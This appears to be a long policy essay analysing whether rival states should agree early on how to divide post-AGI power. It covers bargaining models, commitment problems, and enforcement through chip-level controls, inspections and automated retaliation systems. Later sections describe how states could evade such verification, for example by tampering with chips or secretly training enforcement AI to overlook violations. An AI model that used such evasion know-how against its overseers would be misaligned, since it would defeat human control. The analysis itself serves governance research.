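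A great power's utility function isn't obvious. Citizens may care little about the difference between half the galaxy and all of it, since they could hardly use half. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think people feel the same way about power. Most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. But a state's leaders may want things that half the resources can't provide, such as being the only superpower or spreading one ideology everywhere. A leader who thinks that sharing the world with the enemy is nearly as bad as losing it will prefer to race.

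The surplus also depends on how much the loser is left with. If the winner would keep 9,000 units and leave its rival 1,000, the surplus at even odds would drop from 98% to 40%, even with logarithmic utility. It would be about 15% if one side were a 90% favourite.

A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a post summarising the paper, suggests that a winner might be generous without having promised anything. After careful thought, some agents might share what they won as if everyone had bought insurance beforehand. A winner could reason, for example, that a rival who thinks as it does would have made the same decision, and that it would have wanted that rival to share. The commenter also supports ordinary deals between states, as long as the states can switch to the better arrangement if it works out, and doesn't assume that everyone will reason this well by the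 time it first matters. A government that is racing an opponent out of distrust shouldn't rely on that opponent's generosity.

### When both sides expect to win

Moorhouse assumes that both sides agree on p. In a real race, each may think it is ahead.

Suppose each government gives itself an 80% chance of winning. With logarithmic utility, each insists on at least 1,585 of the 10,000 units, so an equal split still suits both. If each gives itself a 95% chance, each insists on 6,310, and no division can satisfy both. When the two are equally confident, a deal is possible only if each puts its chance at no more than about 92.5%. With square-root utility, that limit drops to about 70%, so two governments that each claimed an 80% chance could no longer make a deal. Risk-neutral governments couldn't make one if their estimates of their own chances added up to more than 100%. These limits extend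 Moorhouse's model, and they suggest that overconfidence could do as much damage as delay.

Overconfidence may also cause the delay. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz studies two people who bargain over a dollar in rounds. In each round, chance determines who makes an offer, and the one who makes more offers has more power. Both overestimate how often they will be chosen, but they learn by watching who is chosen. Yildiz proves that they will wait until a date that both could have predicted from the start, and then agree.

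The two negotiators wait because each expects events to prove him right. He thinks that after a few more rounds she will realise how weak her position is and accept his terms, and she thinks the same about him. If they were too stubborn to learn anything, they would agree immediately, however overconfident they were, because neither could hope to change the other's mind. If they learn quickly at first and are very patient, they can wait for a very long time. They settle when the learning slows down, well before their disagreement has become negligible.

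Rivals in an AI race are likely to learn a lot about their chances, so they could easily get stuck in this way. Getting stuck would hurt them more than it hurts the people in the model, who can still share the dollar after they learn their chances. In a race, the same evidence that leads one government to believe it is losing will lead the other to believe it can win without a deal.

Yildiz also considers a case closer to a race, in which bargaining ends on a fixed date and the last person to make an offer takes everything. The two bargainers wait until then if the sum of their estimates of their own chances of making that offer, multiplied by what a future dollar is worth today, is more than 1. If each gives himself a 60% chance and a future dollar is worth 95 cents today, the product is 1.14, so they wait. Yildiz assumes that the bargainers don't mind risk, and more cautious ones would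 settle more readily. But governments that want an early settlement should probably start by comparing their estimates of who is ahead.

### Learning about the terms

In Moorhouse's model, the parties learn only who will win as time passes. They already know what a unit of resources is worth to them and which terms are good, so it is unsurprising that they should sign as soon as possible. The reasons for waiting in the previous section all depend on things the model leaves out, such as better advice and moral reflection. The model alone therefore isn't enough to determine when the parties should sign.

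Gaballo and Ordonez's *The Two Faces of Information* models two effects of public information. It helps people prepare, but it also stops them from sharing risks. A farmer who learns in spring that there will be a drought can plant a hardier crop, but she can no longer find anyone to insure her usual one. Even free and precise information does harm when the loss of insurance outweighs the benefit of preparing, though under other conditions people are better off with the information.

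The table above can be used to compare the two effects in a race. Suppose today's terms are poor, so that each side would get only part of the value of its 5,000 units, and that the two sides would certainly find and sign good terms if they waited. Waiting until one side is a 90% favourite is worthwhile if today's terms would waste more than about 8% of the value. Waiting until one side has a 99% chance is worthwhile only if they would waste more than 59%. If the sides can learn the right terms only after someone has won, waiting is worthwhile only if today's terms would waste more than 98%. A fairly small improvement in terms can therefore justify a short delay, but almost no improvement is large enough to justify waiting until the winner has no need to negotiate.

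That comparison assumes that the parties know roughly how bad today's terms might be, but they may not have thought of the most important possibilities at all. *The Value of Information in Risk-Sharing Environments with Unawareness* (2018) gives examples in which people are unaware of some of what could happen. Public information can then benefit some of them at the expense of others, instead of hurting everyone as Hirshleifer's result would suggest.

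The parties may be negotiating over the wrong thing. One reader of the post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* would rather have the United States and China build a single superintelligence together and direct it towards what is good, which would avoid a split. Another would prefer that they agree not to build one until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely. Either proposal would remove much of the uncertainty about who wins, which is what the equal split insures against.

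### Fairness before the outcome is known

Uncertainty can also make a settlement fairer. This is the idea behind the veil of ignorance, in which people choose an arrangement without knowing their own place in it. In one of its two main versions, Harsanyi (1955) argued that if people behind the veil want the best result on average, they will choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. In the other, Rawls (1971) thought people behind the veil would be more cautious and choose the arrangement in which the worst-off do best.

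In the two-power model, both versions favour an equal split when each side is equally likely to win. An equal split gives the highest total of the two logarithms, and no other split leaves the worse-off side with more. Moorhouse argues that the more evenly the parties share their ignorance, the more their agreement will resemble one that serves everyone's welfare. Once they know their positions, the terms depend on what each could get without a deal. In the table, a side with a 90% chance of winning gets about 70% of everything because it is ahead, regardless of what its people need.

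Bostrom and colleagues make a similar argument about people in general. Nobody is sure when advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, so most people would benefit from a scheme that works like insurance by redistributing some of the gains. They would extend the scheme to power as well as wealth, so that everyone keeps some control over their own life.

An early settlement might also be better for people who don't care which country wins. Moorhouse fears that a single autocrat could force his narrow values on everyone and leave nobody a way out. With two systems, people can compare them and perhaps move between them, and groups with different values can trade. He thinks someone unsure which moral views are right should prefer having two systems to staking the whole future on one view.

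But the veil in a race is only partial, as Moorhouse acknowledges, because each side knows which country it is. The race therefore gives them a reason to share, but not to count people equally. If one country has four times as many people as the other, an equal split between the states gives each person in the smaller country four times as much. The larger country could object that nobody ignorant of their nationality would choose this. The smaller one could reply that it has the same chance of winning and won't accept less.

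The governments also know that they are in the race, so the two rivals can agree on terms that are fair to each other while ignoring that a citizen of Bolivia or Kenya has almost no chance of living in the country that wins.

### Dividing what belongs to others

Moorhouse's basic case for early deals is that everyone who signs is better off and nobody else is hurt. That is plausible when two people insure each other's houses, but much less plausible when two states divide the future between them.

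Spain and Portugal made such a deal in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas. *Don't settle for less than 3 galaxies*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that Columbus returned from the Americas in March 1493 and the two crowns finished negotiating within 15 months. They had no maps, only accounts of one voyage to the Caribbean, and hadn't established that Columbus had reached a new continent. They still drew a line through the non-Christian world and gave Spain the west and Portugal the east, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese.

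The essay's main concern is that powerful groups may soon divide space as quickly and with as little understanding. The treaty may also have been a reasonable bargain for both signatories and a terrible one for others. Neither crown knew exactly what lay on its side of the line, so each could see the division as a fair gamble. The crowns exempted land under Christian rulers, but the people living in the Americas had no say in who would claim their country.

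A treaty about the future could repeat this on a larger scale. If the United States and China agreed to split the Solar System in half, each would be promising the other things that neither owns. Other states and people who haven't been born yet might have as good a claim to those resources.

Whether a deal between the two leading countries hurts other countries depends on what would have happened without it. If one country would have taken everything, the others lose nothing when two share it, and they may gain if the two have to compete for their support. But if the race might have ended without a clear winner, or if other countries could have caught up, the deal might take away their best chance of a share. Two great powers with a common interest in defending their halves would be hard for anyone else to challenge.

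Bostrom and colleagues give another reason why outsiders deserve a share. Developing superintelligence may put everyone in danger, including people who never agreed to it. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the risk, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a corresponding share of the benefits. They suggest that, as a general principle, people who endanger others should compensate them for the risk itself, since compensation may be impossible after a disaster.

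Including everyone might cost the leaders little if the economy grows enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare. For about eight billion people, the income alone would require an economy of around $6,400 trillion, dozens of times the size of today's.

The United States and China could also set aside more for the rest of the world early in the race. At even odds in Moorhouse's model, they could set aside half of all resources, or 5,000 units. Each would keep 2,500 units, 25 times what it needs to prefer the deal to racing. Once one of them had a 99% chance of winning, they could set aside at most 879 units before one of them preferred to race.

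But the leaders don't need the outsiders' consent in this model, so they have no selfish reason to set anything aside. Other countries would have to offer something in return or be able to obstruct the deal, perhaps because they make essential parts for the computers. Including them would take time, and Moorhouse notes that in deals among many individuals, each additional party can hold out for better terms. The two leaders might therefore settle faster alone, as Spain and Portugal did, but they would have no right to expect the rest of the world to regard the result as legitimate.

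## Can a settlement made during the race be enforced afterwards?

Suppose both governments sign the diplomat's treaty and one of them wins the race five years later. The treaty entitles the loser to half of everything, but the winner no longer needs the loser's cooperation, and no court can force it to comply. If both governments could foresee this when they signed, they had little reason to rely on the treaty even then.

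### The commitment problem

A *commitment problem* arises when a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Political scientists have used the idea to explain wars. Fighting is destructive, so two states should do better by agreeing on roughly what a war would decide, without fighting it. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such agreements exist under very broad conditions. Two of its explanations for why rational states still fight are that they hide how strong they are and have reason to bluff, and that they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain.

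A made-up example shows how this can cause a war. Two states, A and B, both want a territory that yields 100 units this decade and 100 the next. Each would lose 20 units in a war, and the winner would hold the territory for both decades. A has a 70% chance of winning today, but B is growing quickly, so A's chance will fall to 10% by the next decade.

If A attacks now, it can expect 120 units, which is 70% of 200 minus the 20 it spends on the war. If A keeps the peace, B can offer it at most all 100 of this decade's units. In the next decade, B will have no reason to give A anything, because A would then spend more on a war than it could expect to win. So A attacks, and B can expect only 40 units. Both would have preferred a deal that gave A 130 units and B 70, but B would have to hand over 30 of A's units after becoming the stronger side, and A has no reason to believe that it would.

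Fearon concluded that B's growth alone doesn't cause this kind of war, because A would accept the deal if B could bind its future self. He described two other commitment problems, one in which each side gains by striking first and one in which the disputed territory is itself a source of power. Powell (2006) showed that the three problems are closely related. In each, power can shift so far and so fast that the side about to lose it can't get adequate compensation in time.

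Winning an AI race would be among the largest and fastest shifts in power. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. A treaty that nobody expects the winner to honour would do little to reduce that risk.

States usually have other reasons to keep their word, such as their reputation and the threat of sanctions. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* observes that these matter little if breaking the deal brings a decisive strategic advantage, since a state that can impose its will on all others needn't worry about their opinion of it.

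### Patient states keep deals but bargain harder

States keep many agreements that no court could enforce, because they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose a deal is worth 10 units a year to each side. A side that cheats gets 15 units in the first year, but the deal then collapses and it gets 6 units in every later year. It gains 5 units once and loses 4 units a year from then on. It should keep the deal if it values each year's units at more than about 56% of the previous year's.

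Patience therefore makes agreements easier to enforce. In his 1998 article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon pointed out that patience also makes them harder to reach, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms if those terms will last a long time.

Suppose one side in the same example is sure that if it refuses to sign for a year, the other will give in and let it have 11 units a year instead of 10. It would lose 4 units while it waits and gain 1 unit every year afterwards, so holding out is worthwhile if it values next year's units at more than 80% of this year's. A government that values them at 60% will sign at once and keep its word. One that values them at 90% will be even more reliable once it has signed, but it may spend years refusing to sign.

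A long-term settlement makes both effects stronger. Its terms could last for decades or centuries, so even a slightly larger share may seem worth a long negotiation. But the race continues during the talks, and governments patient enough to be good treaty partners could still be bargaining when one of them wins.

Patience also helps a deal hold only if the cheated side can still punish the cheater the following year, which it can't do after a decisive breakout.

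### How safe a breakout has to be

Moorhouse's figures let us estimate how strong enforcement needs to be, though he doesn't do this calculation. Suppose a state holds 5,000 units under the treaty and tries to take everything. It gets 10,000 if it succeeds and is left with 1 if it fails.

A state deciding whether to break the treaty faces the same gamble as when it decided whether to accept an equal split, so the same thresholds apply. It gains by breaking the treaty only if its chance of success is above about 92.5% with logarithmic utility, 70% with square-root utility, or 50% if it is risk-neutral.

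Enforcement therefore has to keep the chance of a successful breakout below these levels for as long as the settlement is supposed to last, but it doesn't have to make cheating impossible. Without any enforcement, a state that has won the race might have a close to 100% chance of breaking out successfully.

The limit also depends on how much each side has under the treaty and on how badly a failed breakout would hurt it:

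| Units held under the treaty | Units left after a failed breakout | Limit with logarithmic utility | Limit with square-root utility | Limit if risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 92.5% | 70% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 70% | 57% | 44% |
| 9,000 | 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 75% | 31% | 10% |

Mild punishment gives states much more reason to break a treaty. If a state that fails just goes back to its 5,000 units, it should attempt a breakout whenever it has any chance of success. A larger share also makes a state more content to keep the treaty, so it may help to give more to whichever side would find cheating easiest. But the other side then has less to lose, and may become the more likely one to cheat.

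Whether a state breaks a treaty depends on how likely its leaders believe they are to succeed. An overconfident government could therefore break a treaty that its rival thought was secure.

A state that means to keep the treaty also gains from signing only if the treaty is likely enough to hold. Suppose the state thinks that only its rival would ever cheat, and that this would leave the state with 1 unit. When the race is even, signing is better than racing only if the state thinks the treaty has more than about a 54% chance of holding. With square-root utility, the threshold rises to 71%. A treaty with a fair chance of collapsing can still be worth signing, as Moorhouse also notes, but one that probably won't hold can be worse than no treaty for whichever side means to keep it.

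### Balanced growth and retaliation

The two states could agree to grow in proportion, so that neither pulls far ahead, and to answer small violations with small reprisals. This would enforce the division of power by preventing either state from winning the race.

Moorhouse gives three conditions for this to work. Each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both sides must care enough about the future. He compares the arrangement to the SALT and START treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals and relied on satellites and on-site inspections.

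He worries that a state might secretly build what it needs to break away. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not better ways of training AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, find a similar weakness in limits on computing power. Algorithms would keep improving under such limits, and a state with more computers could run AI research assistants on them to improve its algorithms faster. Aarne and Petrie also consider limiting what AI systems can do, but this would require tests that a determined state couldn't fool, and nobody knows how to make such tests reliably.

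Balanced growth is also hard to restore once it has failed. A state that discovers a small violation can match it, but if its rival is already growing much faster, it may never catch up.

### Mutual vulnerability

Two states that can't stop each other from growing could each keep the ability to wreck what the other has built. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences against nuclear missiles so that neither could attack and expect to escape retaliation.

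For AI, Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in 2025. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes how, under this proposal, the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres could sustain cooperation between the United States and China. A state would then need a much larger lead before it could safely break a deal. Aarne and Petrie suggest a less violent version, in which AI chips need a regularly renewed licence to operate, which each bloc of countries can withhold from the others. They don't expect the blocs to use this power often, but it would give a state that had fallen behind something to bargain with.

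If a settlement relies on each side being vulnerable to attack, that vulnerability must last as long as the settlement does. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's place in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, but the United States withdrew in 2002. In an AI race, the leader could make itself less vulnerable by hiding its data centres, moving them underground or into space, or using AI to find a defence that neither side had imagined when they signed.

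The leader could promise not to develop anything that threatened its rival's nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely hard to verify over the long term, because the rival might have to monitor the leader's entire research system. The rival could also be far behind in wealth and general technology by the time an unforeseen technology appeared. They therefore expect states that are behind to prefer to use their remaining military and economic power early to demand limits on how far ahead anyone can get, although the leader would much rather offer the narrower promise.

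### AI systems that carry out the terms

A threat to retaliate works only if the rival believes it. A government that has already lost may see no point in destroying its rival's data centres and inviting an attack on itself. Moorhouse suggests that each side could hand the decision to AI systems designed to retaliate anyway. He compares them to Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. AI systems could be more discriminating than Dead Hand, answering a small violation with a small response.

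Each side could also bind itself more directly by installing AI systems that would damage its own economy or armed forces if it broke the treaty. It could then let the other side inspect those systems.

But each side would have to trust what it saw during the inspection. A state might display an honest system while secretly keeping the means to switch it off, or might secretly train it to overlook certain violations. The systems might also make mistakes, and a system that retaliated against an imaginary violation could destroy a treaty that both governments wanted to keep. Moorhouse adds that the people in charge may find such methods too strange and untested to rely on, even if they would work.

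AI chips could help enforce a settlement. Aarne and Petrie study chips with a built-in security processor, which could show another country how the owner had used the chip or block forbidden computations. All or most of the treaty's members would have to sign any change to the rules electronically, so no member could abandon the treaty overnight. A member could start making unrestricted chips, but that would take time and give the others a chance to react.

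They describe several problems with this plan. It is hard to write a program that can identify dangerous computations from technical information alone, especially when nobody fully understands the technology yet. A member might also discover a flaw that exempted its own chips from the rules while other members' chips remained restricted. If changing the rules required every member's signature, that member could then block any repair.

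Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If it slipped in only ten, the chance would be about 1%. Breaking limits on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a single one might be enough to extract a powerful model. They would therefore add other checks, such as cameras in factories and representatives from each bloc on site.

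### An enforcer that both sides build

The two states could instead build a separate force strong enough to stop either of them from breaking the deal. Moorhouse imagines an impartial military controlled by AI systems that enforce the treaty and otherwise keep order.

Nobody has managed to create a world police force of this kind. Any force strong enough to do the job would be the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Moorhouse thinks AI could change this, because the two sides could together design the systems that control the force and make them, in principle, resistant to tampering and easy to check.

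Rivals would find it hard to trust a military force they had designed together, because if one of them hid a way to take control of it, that side could use it to conquer the other. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar worry about security chips, and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately introduced subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. To guard against this, two blocs could each design a security processor to the same specification, and the device would shut down if the processors gave different results. But both blocs would still have to trust the part that compared the results and the casing that protected it. A military force would be harder to check because it would have far more parts than a chip, and a hidden weakness would be more dangerous because some of those parts would be weapons.

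### Developing AI together

The two states could also combine their programmes. Moorhouse cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for the major powers to develop frontier AI jointly. More generally, he suggests that rivals could merge functions they both perform, so that each depends on the other. European Union countries merged their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less likely.

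A joint project would address the cause of the commitment problem, because neither country would have its own system to dominate the other with. But the country hosting the computers might be able to seize them. If both countries kept full copies of every model, either could leave the project and continue alone. Each would also suspect the other of running a secret programme, so they would still need inspections. Aarne and Petrie call a joint project a significant political demand today, though they think it could grow out of more modest arrangements for sharing models.

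These methods can support one another. Inspections could make balanced growth safer, and a partly merged chip industry could make secret programmes harder to supply. Moorhouse is fairly unsure whether any combination would be enough for a deal this important, but he is more hopeful than not.

### Detection delay and verification

Most of these methods depend on one side noticing in time that the other has cheated. Three recent models of this problem cover limits on how the parties develop AI, but not the division of power afterwards.

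Aarne and Petrie's model is the simplest. Two powers have agreed to follow rules on AI development, and each can secretly break them. Once one detects the other's violation, both race without restrictions. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power, winning the race is worth U, and losing is worth 0. The race also ends in a disaster worth 0 to both with probability d. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay as long as:

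chance of winning after cheating first < 1 / (U × (1 − d))

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of disaster is 10%, the limit is about 74%. They think inspections could be quick enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning below that. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to about 56%. If the chance of disaster is high enough, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to beat its rival. They give this threshold as 1/U, where U is the value of winning, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U is 1.5.

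They find that an agreement based only on inspections and one enforced automatically by chips would be vulnerable in different ways. If a state breaks an inspection agreement, its rival can respond quickly, so cheating brings only a small advantage. But both states still have many unrestricted computers, and the race that follows could be extremely fast. Cheating is harder under automatic enforcement, but a state that managed it could get much further ahead, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

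In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, and if either firm's technology is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

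When the risk of disaster is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because each does better by racing. When the risk is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high, it is no longer stable for both firms to race whatever happens. Faster safety progress and greater patience also favour restraint, which agrees with the more hopeful half of Fearon's argument.

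Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its progress for a fixed time. A firm that speeds up during that time builds a lead before its rival can react, and keeps it even if the rival then races at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint therefore survives only if progress stays hidden for a short enough time, but if the risk is high enough, restraint can survive however long progress is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

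*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Each country receives 2.5 units if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 if both race. A country caught cheating in time ends up back in the race, so it receives 1. Catching cheaters about 32% of the time is therefore enough to deter them, since a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1 average about 2.5, the same as keeping the pause. But a state that tried anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A government that can't accept that risk needs more monitoring than deterrence requires.

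The pause becomes harder to monitor over time because both countries keep adding computers, even though neither uses them to develop more capable AI. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it started a secret programme on the first day of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors therefore have to find violations faster to give the leader time to respond, and eventually the burden of inspection outweighs the value of the pause for both countries.

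In Gan's main example, the pause can last at most 18.9 months. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after detecting a violation, the limit drops to 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting. If the countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify this, the pause becomes more valuable to both and can last 25.5 months.

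These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence of what real governments would accept. He also counts a breakout as successful even if it overtakes the leader only briefly. In his main example, the leader would still reach the most advanced stage of AI first if it restarted on schedule.

Gan finds that closely matched rivals are harder to monitor. If the follower is still six months behind but has as many computers as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original cost the two countries can't sustain a pause. The gains from sharing are largest when each side has an even chance of winning, but that may also be when each has the least time to catch the other cheating.

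The threat to resume the race may not be believable either. In his main example, Gan assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When he uses the 80% risk from the scenario he based the model on, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart such a dangerous race. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. At the original monitoring cost, the pause then works only from month 6.1 to 10.4.

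These results may not apply to a long-term settlement. In all three models, the parties hold back partly because they fear a shared disaster, and that fear may fade once the most dangerous period is over. Without any risk of disaster, Aarne and Petrie's limit of 74% falls to 67%. A state that breaks a pause also has to win the race, whereas one that breaks a settlement after winning may face nobody who can stop it. Inspectors who know how to count chips won't necessarily know how to check whether a government is secretly preparing to take its rival's share of the Solar System.

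The models are more directly useful for the period before anyone has won. If two states can enforce limits on development, they can keep the race undecided for longer and put a division of power into practice while both are still strong enough to defend it.

### England after 1688

Countries face a similar problem within their own borders, because a government strong enough to protect its citizens' property is also strong enough to take it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, recounts Douglass North and Barry Weingast's famous explanation of how England dealt with this problem.

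Before 1688, the English Crown often changed or broke the terms of its loans, so wary lenders charged it high interest. The king might sincerely promise to repay, but he could change his mind once he had the money. After the revolution of 1688–89, he needed Parliament's consent for major changes to taxes or loan terms, and Parliament committed itself to funding the state. Parliament could also credibly threaten to remove a king who broke the bargain, since the country had just replaced one.

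North and Weingast called the arrangement "self-enforcing" because the most important people on each side had reasons to keep to it after making it. The king needed money that only Parliament could reliably provide, and he risked his throne if he tried to take the money by force, so nobody had to trust his character.

The essay contrasts this with Prussia under Frederick the Great, who believed in religious tolerance and the abolition of torture, but nothing bound his successors to these values. The winner of an AI race might be equally well-meaning, but its promises could last only as long as its current leaders stay in charge.

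The English settlement worked because the Crown still needed Parliament's money years after the revolution, and Parliament could still bring down a king. Advanced AI could remove both checks. A government with automated factories and an automated army might not need taxpayers, soldiers or foreign lenders, and it might be impossible to remove. The essay therefore argues that constraints on AI developers must be in place before the technology gives them this much power.

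For the two rivals, this means a written promise to share won't be enough. The side that loses the race must still have something the winner needs or fears. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could deliberately spread the production of advanced chips among themselves, so that no single state or bloc could make them alone. They point out that even now no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. A winner that wanted to break the settlement would first have to build the missing factories, which would give the other side some time to respond. That time might be short if AI made building factories much faster.

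## Does an early settlement slow the race or speed it up?

A treaty that both states trust would affect their behavior long before either has won. If it guarantees the loser a decent share, both have less reason to hurry. But if it divides everything according to who is ahead on a certain day, both have a reason to hurry until that day.

### A smaller gap between winning and losing

Economists often model races as a contest associated with Gordon Tullock (1980). Each side decides how much to spend, and neither gets its money back, whoever wins. A side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so if one state spends 30 and the other 10, the first has a 75% chance.

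Suppose the winner gets W and the loser gets L. A state that spends x against a rival spending y can expect:

L + (W − L) × x / (x + y) − x

A competitor should keep spending until one more unit would raise its expected prize by only one unit. If it spends x and its rival spends y, this happens when (W − L) × y / (x + y)² = 1, where W is the value of winning and L is the value of losing. Two equal rivals spend the same amount, so each spends (W − L) / 4.

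| Winner's share | Loser's share | Gap | Each side spends | Each side's average gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| 70 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A 70/30 treaty therefore cuts each side's spending from 25 to 10, because each has less to gain by winning. The cut doesn't require either state to become more trusting or generous.

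The saving is largest when the rivals are evenly matched. If one state's spending counted four times as much as its rival's, it would win 80% of the time, and each would spend 16 units in a winner-takes-all race. A 70/30 treaty would then save each state 9.6 units, instead of the 15 it would save each of two evenly matched rivals.

Some of the effort in a race produces useful technology, so less effort isn't always better. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models a race between two AI labs in which an organiser uses the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes to make both labs work harder. Even in that model, half the effort goes into an AI model that nobody deploys. A treaty that closed the gap could delay some discoveries, but the delay may be worthwhile if the extra effort reduces safety.

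There are reasons to expect an early settlement to slow the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A settlement that guaranteed each side a share would make falling behind easier to accept. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that developers who race have less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them, so a slower race should give them more time.

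### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

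Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds.

Suppose enmity is 1 and everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a level just below 0.3. It would do so, because it prefers a 30% chance of its own success to a 50% chance of a success it considers worthless. The leader must therefore take fewer precautions, until its rival would gain nothing by overtaking it:

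leader's safety level = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

In this case, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the chance would fall to 60%.

A treaty that divides the prize can have the same effect as lower enmity. If each state cares only about its own share, giving the winner 70% and the loser 30% means the loser gets 43% as much as the winner, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.57. The leader's safety level then rises from 20% to 35%. The leader does even better by giving its rival 44.4% of the prize, because the rival then has no reason to overtake it, even if the leader is fully safe. The leader is then certain to get 55.6% of the prize, instead of having a 20% chance of getting all of it.

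In that example, the leader gains by sharing even though it knows it will win. The earlier argument about insurance misses this because it leaves out the danger that the race creates. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found a similar result for companies that promise to donate part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. The donations don't go to the loser, but they still narrow the gap between winning and losing as long as both companies value the causes. A company that learns it is ahead would like to promise less, but it often still prefers the original promise to none.

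But Bova and colleagues find that a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without any agreement gains nothing from promising to share and gives up some of its profits. The danger of the race can therefore keep the leader interested in sharing for longer than insurance would, but not once its rivals have no real chance of catching up.

### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take the most care when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster in that case, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own capability, and a 42% risk if each knows everyone's.

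A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether taking fewer precautions would win it the race or endanger a victory it would have had anyway. Once it learns that a rival is close behind, it can see that it will lose unless it takes the risk. When teams have full information, reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42% to 23%. States will probably learn more about each other as the race goes on, so agreeing on shares beforehand could make that information less dangerous.

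The danger also grows with the number of teams. When the teams have no information, the risk is zero with two teams and 60% with five. A treaty between two states may therefore do less than the simple contest suggests if other serious competitors haven't joined.

However, secrecy isn't always safer. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose when to stop developing a dangerous technology. In their model of hidden progress, restraint can break down if each firm learns too late what the other has done, and both may continue until disaster strikes.

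These results are about different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so learning that the race is close can only change how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's restraint. Ideally, two states could see that both are keeping an agreement without learning exactly who is ahead, but inspectors would probably find it hard to reveal one without the other.

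### Whether both sides would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would choose to pause the development of superintelligence. Each state can race, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which is safe but makes it less likely to win. In the model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage.

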